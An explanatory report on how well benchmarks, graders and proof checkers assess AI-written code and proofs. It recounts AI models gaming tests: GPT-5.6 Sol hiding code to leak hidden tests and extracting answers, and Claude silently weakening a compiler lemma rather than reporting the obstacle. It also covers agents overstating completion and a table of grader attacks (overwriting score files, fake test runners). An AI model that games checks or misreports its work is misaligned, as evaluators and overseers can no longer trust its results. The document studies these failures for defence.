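One task asks for a change to pylint, a Python linter, so that its diagrams show the types declared by programmers. The tests import a function called *get_annotation*, which is not named in the request. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of the code's behaviour runs. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function of the library SymPy. The developers' original change fixed three faults, and the tests check all three, so a model can fix the described fault and still fail.

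In its summary, OpenAI attributes all of the 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed count covers flaws in the tests, the descriptions or both. OpenAI also chose tasks that were hard for a model, where flawed tests are likely to be common, so the percentage does not apply to the full benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

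Models sometimes pass such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires an *edit_only* parameter that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes, which were in their training data.

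OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, while engineers in a separate review, five per task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

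Some tests in SWE-bench Pro rejected correct code, and others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed broken ones amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. On those tasks, it may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix or benefited from a weak test, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

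A model may also find an existing solution while it works. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

### How to score a model that cheats

When an agent attacks the tests, an evaluator has to decide how to count the result. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

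GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, its intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
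| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule assumes the model would have failed without cheating, which may not be true. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a legitimate success.

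METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest corresponds to nearly seven working weeks. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

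### Protecting the tests from the agent

Better protection can prevent some of these attempts from succeeding. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, designed their benchmark's graders assuming that an agent's code may be hostile. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, such as upgrading an interpreter for the programming language Lua to the next version. The agent starts each step with its code from the end of the previous one.

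After each step, the grader copies the agent's work into a separate, isolated container. It rebuilds the program from source, so a prebuilt program left by the agent can't affect the result. The agent's code then runs without permission to read the expected outputs or write the score. If the build fails or some tests do not run, the step scores zero.

Some tasks use public official test suites that a model could have memorised, so their graders add altered versions of the tests. For software that processes Ethereum transactions, for example, they change the account balances and transaction limits, which changes the correct outputs, so an agent that stored the published answers would fail.

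The researchers also attacked their own graders during development. These are some of the attacks that worked before they added a defence.

| Attack | Result | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the file that holds the score | Step passed | The score goes through a channel that the agent cannot write to |
| A planted test runner reports that every test passed | Step passed | The grader loads its own test runner first |
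| A program reads the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 tests passed | The agent's code has no permission to read them |
| A cache returns stored answers to repeated inputs | 194-fold speed-up (reference solution: 38-fold) | The inputs change on every timed call |

These defences cover the attacks that the researchers thought of, but a model may find others. They also don't prevent a test from checking the wrong thing. To reduce that risk, Zeng and colleagues based each request and its tests on the same published material, such as a language standard, and had expert engineers compare the two. The researchers acknowledge that some graders may still reject correct behaviour or miss a fault. An agent must pass every step to solve a task, so if a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, an agent that did everything right would fail about 15% of eight-step tasks.

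### Agents' reports of their own success

Multi-step SWE also tests self-verification by current agents, since each agent decides when it has finished a step. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved the whole task in 18.5% of its attempts and passed 56.8% of individual steps. Lack of time was rarely the reason for failure, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

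Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify a sample of 2,157 final reports without telling it whether the steps had passed. The agent reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming in 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed steps. In another 26% of failed steps, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway. A report of complete work with no named shortcoming therefore raises the chance that a step passed only from 35% to 43%. Such reports were more informative when Claude Opus 5.5 was the agent, raising the chance from 57% to 74%.

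Agents usually stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. When building a layout engine for web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every visible test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Two visible tests covered floating layouts, compared with 22 hidden tests.

An agent's own tests can repeat its misunderstanding of the task. While building an email server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the standard in its workspace gave the right order. Successful runs more often checked the code against something independent. While building software for encrypted connections, one successful agent found and built an outside conformance suite, then fixed the bugs the suite exposed.

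### What passing hidden tests leaves open

SpecBench has an average of 93 hidden tests per task. The researchers chose them to exercise particular combinations of features rather than to sample users' inputs at random, so passing them all does not bound the failure rate users would see. By the earlier calculation, passing 93 random tests would rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap does not prove a program correct in every use.

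The hidden tests can also miss the same faults as the visible ones. SpecBench included 61 invalid programs, which exposed the fault in Claude's C Compiler. Without them, the compiler would have looked almost perfect on both the visible and hidden tests.

Unlike a proof, a hidden test can check a requirement that is missing from the formal specification. In Vempaty and colleagues' experiments, 11% to 15% of fully verified programs failed hidden tests. But a hidden test can find such an omission only if its author thought of the requirement and chose an input that reveals the fault.

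## Case reports of faults in verified software and proof checkers

Some people attack finished verified programs or proof checkers and publish the faults they find. Each report traces a fault to a particular place, which proves that faults can occur there. The reports can't show how common faults are, because people publish the attacks that succeed and rarely count the ones that fail.

Many of these faults lie in the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a verified result to hold. It includes the kernel or solver, the compiler, the runtime (the supporting code that a compiled program uses while it runs), the hardware, and any stated assumptions. Other faults lie in the specification or in code that the proofs did not cover.

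### A verified compression library

The library zlib compresses data, and a great deal of software uses it. Ten AI agents rewrote it in Lean, under the name lean-zip, and proved theorems about the result. Slides by the Lean team present it as a program that an AI converted, ran through the test suite and proved correct. The main theorem, in Dafny's style, is this:

```
Decompress(Compress(data, level)) == data   // if data is under one gigabyte
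```

This theorem is weaker than the word "correct" suggests. It doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that Compress did not produce. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Other proofs in lean-zip cover some of what this theorem leaves out by verifying parts of the compression format.

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan used a Claude agent to look for faults in lean-zip, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library, because he thought Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known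 attacks on zlib, and used several tools that detect memory errors.

| Part of the program | What Claude found | What the proofs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression code in Lean | No memory faults | The main theorem and others |
| Archive reader, which opens ZIP files | A crash | Nothing |
| Lean's runtime | A memory fault | Nothing, although every compiled Lean program relies on it |

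The archive reader used the size stated inside a file without checking it. A tiny file with an enormous stated size could make the program request more memory than the machine had and then stop. The ordinary *unzip* program first compares the stated size with the real one.

The runtime fault is more serious. When a program requested an extremely large array, the runtime miscalculated the size, reserved far too little memory and could then write past the end of it. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it could affect programs other than lean-zip. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan published his report.

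Readers may object to Gopinathan's title, because neither fault was in anything Lean had proved. The archive reader had no theorems, the runtime is written in C++, and the kernel, which checks the proofs, played no part in either fault. Gopinathan agrees that both faults were outside what the proofs covered. They still matter, because people install the whole program and a crash affects them the same way wherever it starts. It is also easy to forget which parts the proofs cover. When Gopinathan describes his set-up, he calls everything he left in place verified code, including the archive reader, and explains only later that the reader had no theorems.

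The clean result for the Lean code over 105 million runs is weaker evidence for the proofs than it may seem, because Claude's tools detected crashes and memory errors, while the main theorem is about whether the output is correct. Lean's language rules also prevent most memory errors in programs that have no theorems at all, and Claude, which assessed the code without knowing about the proofs, attributed the result to those rules. An unverified Lean version of zlib might have done just as well, but nobody tested one.

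### Older tests of a compiler and three distributed systems

Gopinathan compares his result with tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the right output in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults to compiler developers. Gopinathan recounts that they found faults in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

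The CompCert result is better evidence for verification than the lean-zip result. Csmith tests for wrong output, which CompCert's theorem rules out, and it exposed faults in the optimisers of other compilers. Similar testing therefore gave different results for the verified and unverified parts.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. One of the specification faults was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out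 each request exactly once.

The unverified code that connects verified software to the rest of the system is a likely place for faults, because it has to make the proof's assumptions true. For example, a proof may assume that data saved to disk survives a crash, and this code then has to save the data safely.

Fonseca and colleagues studied three research systems and could count only the faults they found, so these numbers don't measure how faults are distributed in verified software generally. Still, they found no faults in the verified protocols, although their search could have found one.

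### A compiler proof that the model weakened

When a model writes the theorem as well as the proof, it can make the theorem easier. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a proof for CertiCoq, which compiles programs written in Rocq's own language. The proof concerns one stage of the compiler, which gives a name to every intermediate result. In Dafny's style, it would turn the first line here into the last two:

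```
r := F(G(x));      // before

y := G(x);         // after
r := F(y);
```

The theorem is that the translated program computes the same result as the original. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a similar stage, and Claude adapted their method. It produced 7,783 lines in about 96 hours, compared with 5,294 in the human proof. Paraskevopoulou gave guidance in ordinary language and wrote almost none of the proof herself, apart from two small repairs near the end of one file.

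The human proof also showed that a program that runs forever still does so after translation. The method is to prove, for every number *n*, that if the original program is still running after *n* steps, the translated program is still running after some number of steps *m*, where *m* is at least *n*. If the original never stops, this holds for every *n*, so the translated program never stops either.

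This claim is false for Claude's stage of the compiler because the translated program can take fewer steps than the original. In Paraskevopoulou's example, the original takes three steps and the translation takes two. At first, instead of reporting the obstacle, Claude deleted the condition that *m* be at least *n*, and then set *m* to zero. Every program is still running after zero steps, so the weakened claim is true of any translation, even one that turns every program into one that stops at once.

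Rocq correctly accepted the proof, since the weakened claim is true. Work on the top-level theorem revealed the change, presumably because that theorem needed the missing condition. Claude also produced a counterexample that explained the difficulty. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

Claude also wrongly assumed that two variables could never coincide, and it left the steps that relied on this unproved. They stayed unproved until Claude handled the case it had excluded. A proof assistant rejects false steps, but it accepts a true theorem even if the theorem requires very little.

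A weakened lemma is often discovered when a later proof needs the missing part. No later proof depends on the final theorem, so a person has to read it to notice that it has become too weak. The training audit that compared every submission with a fixed specification would catch this kind of change, but it needs a trusted original, and here Claude had also drafted the statements. Paraskevopoulou describes one instance in detail but doesn't count how often Claude tried something similar.

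### What "length" means in leftpad

A specification can also change its meaning without any change to its text. The function leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Hillel Wayne runs a project that collects formally verified versions in many languages, partly as a joke. The central postcondition looks roughly like this:

```
  ensures Length(result) == Max(n, Length(text))
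```

Padding the word "résumé" to a length of 10 should add four characters. But a computer can store "é" either as one code or as a plain "e" followed by a code for the accent, and the two forms look the same. The verified Lean and Java programs add four characters to the first form but only two to the second, because they count its accents as separate characters, for a length of eight.

The Lean and Java programs also give different outputs for a treble clef symbol. The Lean program counts the symbol as one code point and adds nine characters, while the Java program counts it as two code units and adds eight. Both programs satisfy their specifications because each specification uses its own language's definition of length.

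In Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), Wayne replies that some users want the text to line up on a screen, but the proofs establish a weaker property. Alignment is hard to prove, since the core Unicode specification runs to 1,243 pages, and it may be impossible to state fully because it depends on the font.

Wayne distinguishes three ways verified code can go wrong: the proof is invalid, the property is wrong, or an assumption is false. He puts leftpad under wrong properties but admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. For instance, well-known informal proofs of binary search treated integers as unlimited in size, which could be called either a wrong property or a false assumption about the machine.

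The leftpad programs are trivial, but the same thing could happen whenever a model translates a verified program. The model could translate every line of a specification from Lean to Java and still change what the specification requires, because "length" means something different in Java. The new proof would be valid, and a reader comparing the two specifications line by line would see no difference.

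### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Most of the faults described so far lay outside the checker, but in July 2026 a checker accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

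On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, accepted the proof. But the proof was invalid, and its success depended on a fault in Lean's kernel.

The fault was in how the kernel handled definitions of new data types. When one type is nested inside another, the kernel builds an extra internal definition. In some cases this step dropped part of the original definition before the kernel had checked it, so an ill-formed expression could get through. Such an expression led to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Someone could therefore have used the fault to "prove" the Collatz conjecture, or to "prove" that any program meets any specification.

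A developer was unlikely to run into this fault by accident. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code makes the check that the kernel lacked, so only code that passes definitions directly to the kernel could trigger the fault. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar used his Collatz proof to help launch his company, which relies on a rival checker with its own correctness proof. Anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could tell that it was not legitimate.

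According to Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, quoted at length by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short contradiction on 28 July and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later and soon published new releases.

According to the postmortem, the second checker, nanoda, made the check that Lean's kernel had missed but lacked an unrelated one. Kumar's proof contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted, in a place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had learned of their checker's fault separately and fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so the proof passed only an outdated version of nanoda.

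Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had only just become available.

### Faults around the kernel

Lean can also accept a false proof when its kernel works as designed. It has two ways to evaluate an expression inside a proof. The kernel can work it out from the definitions, or Lean can compile and run it and accept the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for extracting substrings that, for one extreme input, gave an empty string when evaluated from its definition but the whole original string when compiled and run. The firm used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million in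 Anthropic's genuine formalisation.

Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a kernel fault. A proof that relies on compiled code carries an extra axiom, which in effect states that the compiler is correct. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and this theorem's list included the extra one, so a careful user could have seen that the compiler was part of the trusted base. The firm found the fault while using GPT-5.6 for code review. The Lean developers fixed the memory-safety part within about three hours and the disagreement within five days.

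Lean's official kernel is small, but it depends on a good deal of other code, including the runtime in which Gopinathan found his memory fault. That fault had no reported effect on proofs, but Lean's release notes for September 2026 describe another runtime fault that did. A counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory an attacker could use this to make Lean accept a false proof. The same release cannot be built with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because faults in those versions could also make Lean accept something false.

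Users can sometimes choose which parts to trust. The Lean team's slides describe SampCert, a verified library for protecting privacy in statistics, which uses its own tool instead of Lean's compiler to produce the final program. Its trusted base therefore includes that tool but not the compiler.

The slides, which come from a competing project, also call Dafny's trusted base "vast". The difference is real, because the usual Dafny workflow depends on the translation into formulas and on the solver Z3, and no small kernel rechecks the result. Most of the benchmark and training results with formal verifiers came from Dafny or tools of similar design.

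### Why the reports give no fault rate

The Collatz fault was one of several found that summer. Patrick Hulin had found an earlier kernel fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Lean release corrected it on 22 July (Lean, 2026). The Lean release notes of 10 August list 12 kernel changes, five of which correct known soundness faults, including Hulin's and Kumar's. The September release closed three more routes to a false proof, bringing the total to eight in less than eight weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three.

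Proof assistants other than Lean are also affected. Machine Logic notes that people have found soundness faults in Isabelle and many others, and work with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven faults in Rocq. The same model wrote Paraskevopoulou's Rocq proof, so a model that can write long proofs in a system may also be able to find faults in that system.

Many of the eight faults in Lean's kernel may have gone unnoticed for years until people began to search with much stronger models, so the count doesn't show that the kernel got worse. It also can't be turned into a rate, because the reports don't include how many hours or attempts the searches took. A period without reported faults doesn't show that a checker has none, since people may not have been looking.

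In October 2025, Wayne wrote that faults in theorem provers are much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. He gave no figures and wrote before these discoveries, but they don't clearly contradict him. According to the Lean release notes, all three September faults require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. Developers writing ordinary Lean code are still far more likely to have problems with a weak specification or an unverified component.

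A language model that earns rewards for accepted proofs is closer to an untrusted source, since some models have learned to cheat their verifier during training. It is unclear whether this has happened with Lean's kernel. The September release notes attribute the discoveries to adversarial testing, which implies that people were looking for the faults. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* raises the possibility that some of OpenAI's discoveries were made when a model in training exploited the faults.

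For untrusted proofs, the Lean project recommends Comparator, which runs the submitted code in isolation, exports the finished proof, and compares what the proof establishes with a statement the user supplied. This would expose a silently weakened theorem, provided someone trustworthy wrote the original. It also keeps hostile code away from the checking process. But Comparator by itself still relied on Lean's kernel, and two of the five soundness faults in the August list could get past it.

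### The case for several independent kernels

De Moura and the Lean team argue that users should check important proofs with more than one kernel. A kernel is small enough for one person to write, so different people can write several in different languages. A false proof then has to pass all of them. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one is faulty, and developers learn of a fault they would have missed by running either kernel alone. Csmith applied the same idea to compilers.

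Two kernels accepted the Collatz proof, but in the postmortem passages that skybrian quotes, De Moura concludes that checking with two kernels still works, because the proof needed a different fault in each. De Moura adds that users need current versions of both. Lean's release notes (2026) for the fix also urge anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda.

The protection a second kernel gives depends on who writes the proofs. The earlier calculation for two independent validators assumes that wrong code arrives by chance, but an attacker can write a single proof that exploits a fault in each kernel. Protection against an attacker therefore depends on how often both kernels have a fault that the attacker knows about. If each kernel has a 10% chance of having such a fault at any given time, and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 1%.

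The kernels may not be independent. They accept the same language, so their programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult features. The same model can search both kernels for faults, and it may have read the public fault reports for each. Kernels can also share code or design. The Lean team's slides list the lean4lean kernel among the independent implementations, but the Lean project's own page for comparing kernels describes it as derived from the official one and "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault.

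Besides the Collatz fault, the three faults from September give some idea of how well the kernels cover for one another.

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type (Collatz) | Does not have the fault, but an old version accepted Kumar's proof because of another fault | Has the fault |
| Stored comparisons that made answers depend on the order of questions | Rejected both known false proofs | Not reported |
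| Term that the kernel failed to classify and did not reject | Accepted the false proof | Probably does not have the fault |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Unaffected, since it does not use Lean's runtime | Not reported, but it is written in Lean |

For each of the four faults, at least one other kernel, if up to date, would probably have rejected the false proof, which supports de Moura. But nanoda alone would have missed one of the faults, and lean4lean would have missed at least the Collatz fault. Someone who had run all three kernels on Kumar's proof with a week-old version of nanoda might have seen three acceptances. Running several kernels therefore helps only if the user treats a single rejection as decisive, even when most of the kernels accept the proof.

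The four known faults are also a selective sample, because they include only those that somebody found in the official kernel. Any unnoticed fault that all the kernels share would be missing from it.

Another approach is to prove a kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the beginnings of such a proof, written in Lean itself, and the work had already exposed one soundness fault. But according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, nested types, where the Collatz fault lay, are among the last areas the project has yet to formalise. A proof written in Lean must also be accepted by some Lean checker. Checking it with unrelated kernels would reduce that circularity but not remove it.

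A newer tool, lean-inductive-models, rewrites complicated type definitions in terms of simpler ones and checks the result. It also caught both false proofs that exploited the stored comparisons.

### Whether reviewers would notice a false proof

Two kernels accepted Kumar's invalid proof, but it fooled no careful reader. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet on whether reviewers will always do so well. The bet is between Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, and Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and it takes 48 hours or more to discover that the proof is flawed.

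Max and Thomas both expect more soundness faults and more cheating by models. Max thinks that models trained against Lean will learn tricks subtle enough to get past expert reviewers. Thomas thinks such tricks are brittle, because Lean lets a reviewer inspect a proof in many ways and a trick must go undetected in all of them. For example, if a reviewer writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean immediately reports an error. Reviewers could run that test automatically on every definition in a proof.

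Thomas worries more about size, since a model can surround a small trick with millions of lines of valid proof. He also acknowledges that he has said little about proofs of subtly misstated theorems. Such a proof counts as flawed under the terms of the bet, but the tests he describes would miss it if the proof itself is valid, because they only check for signs of tampering.
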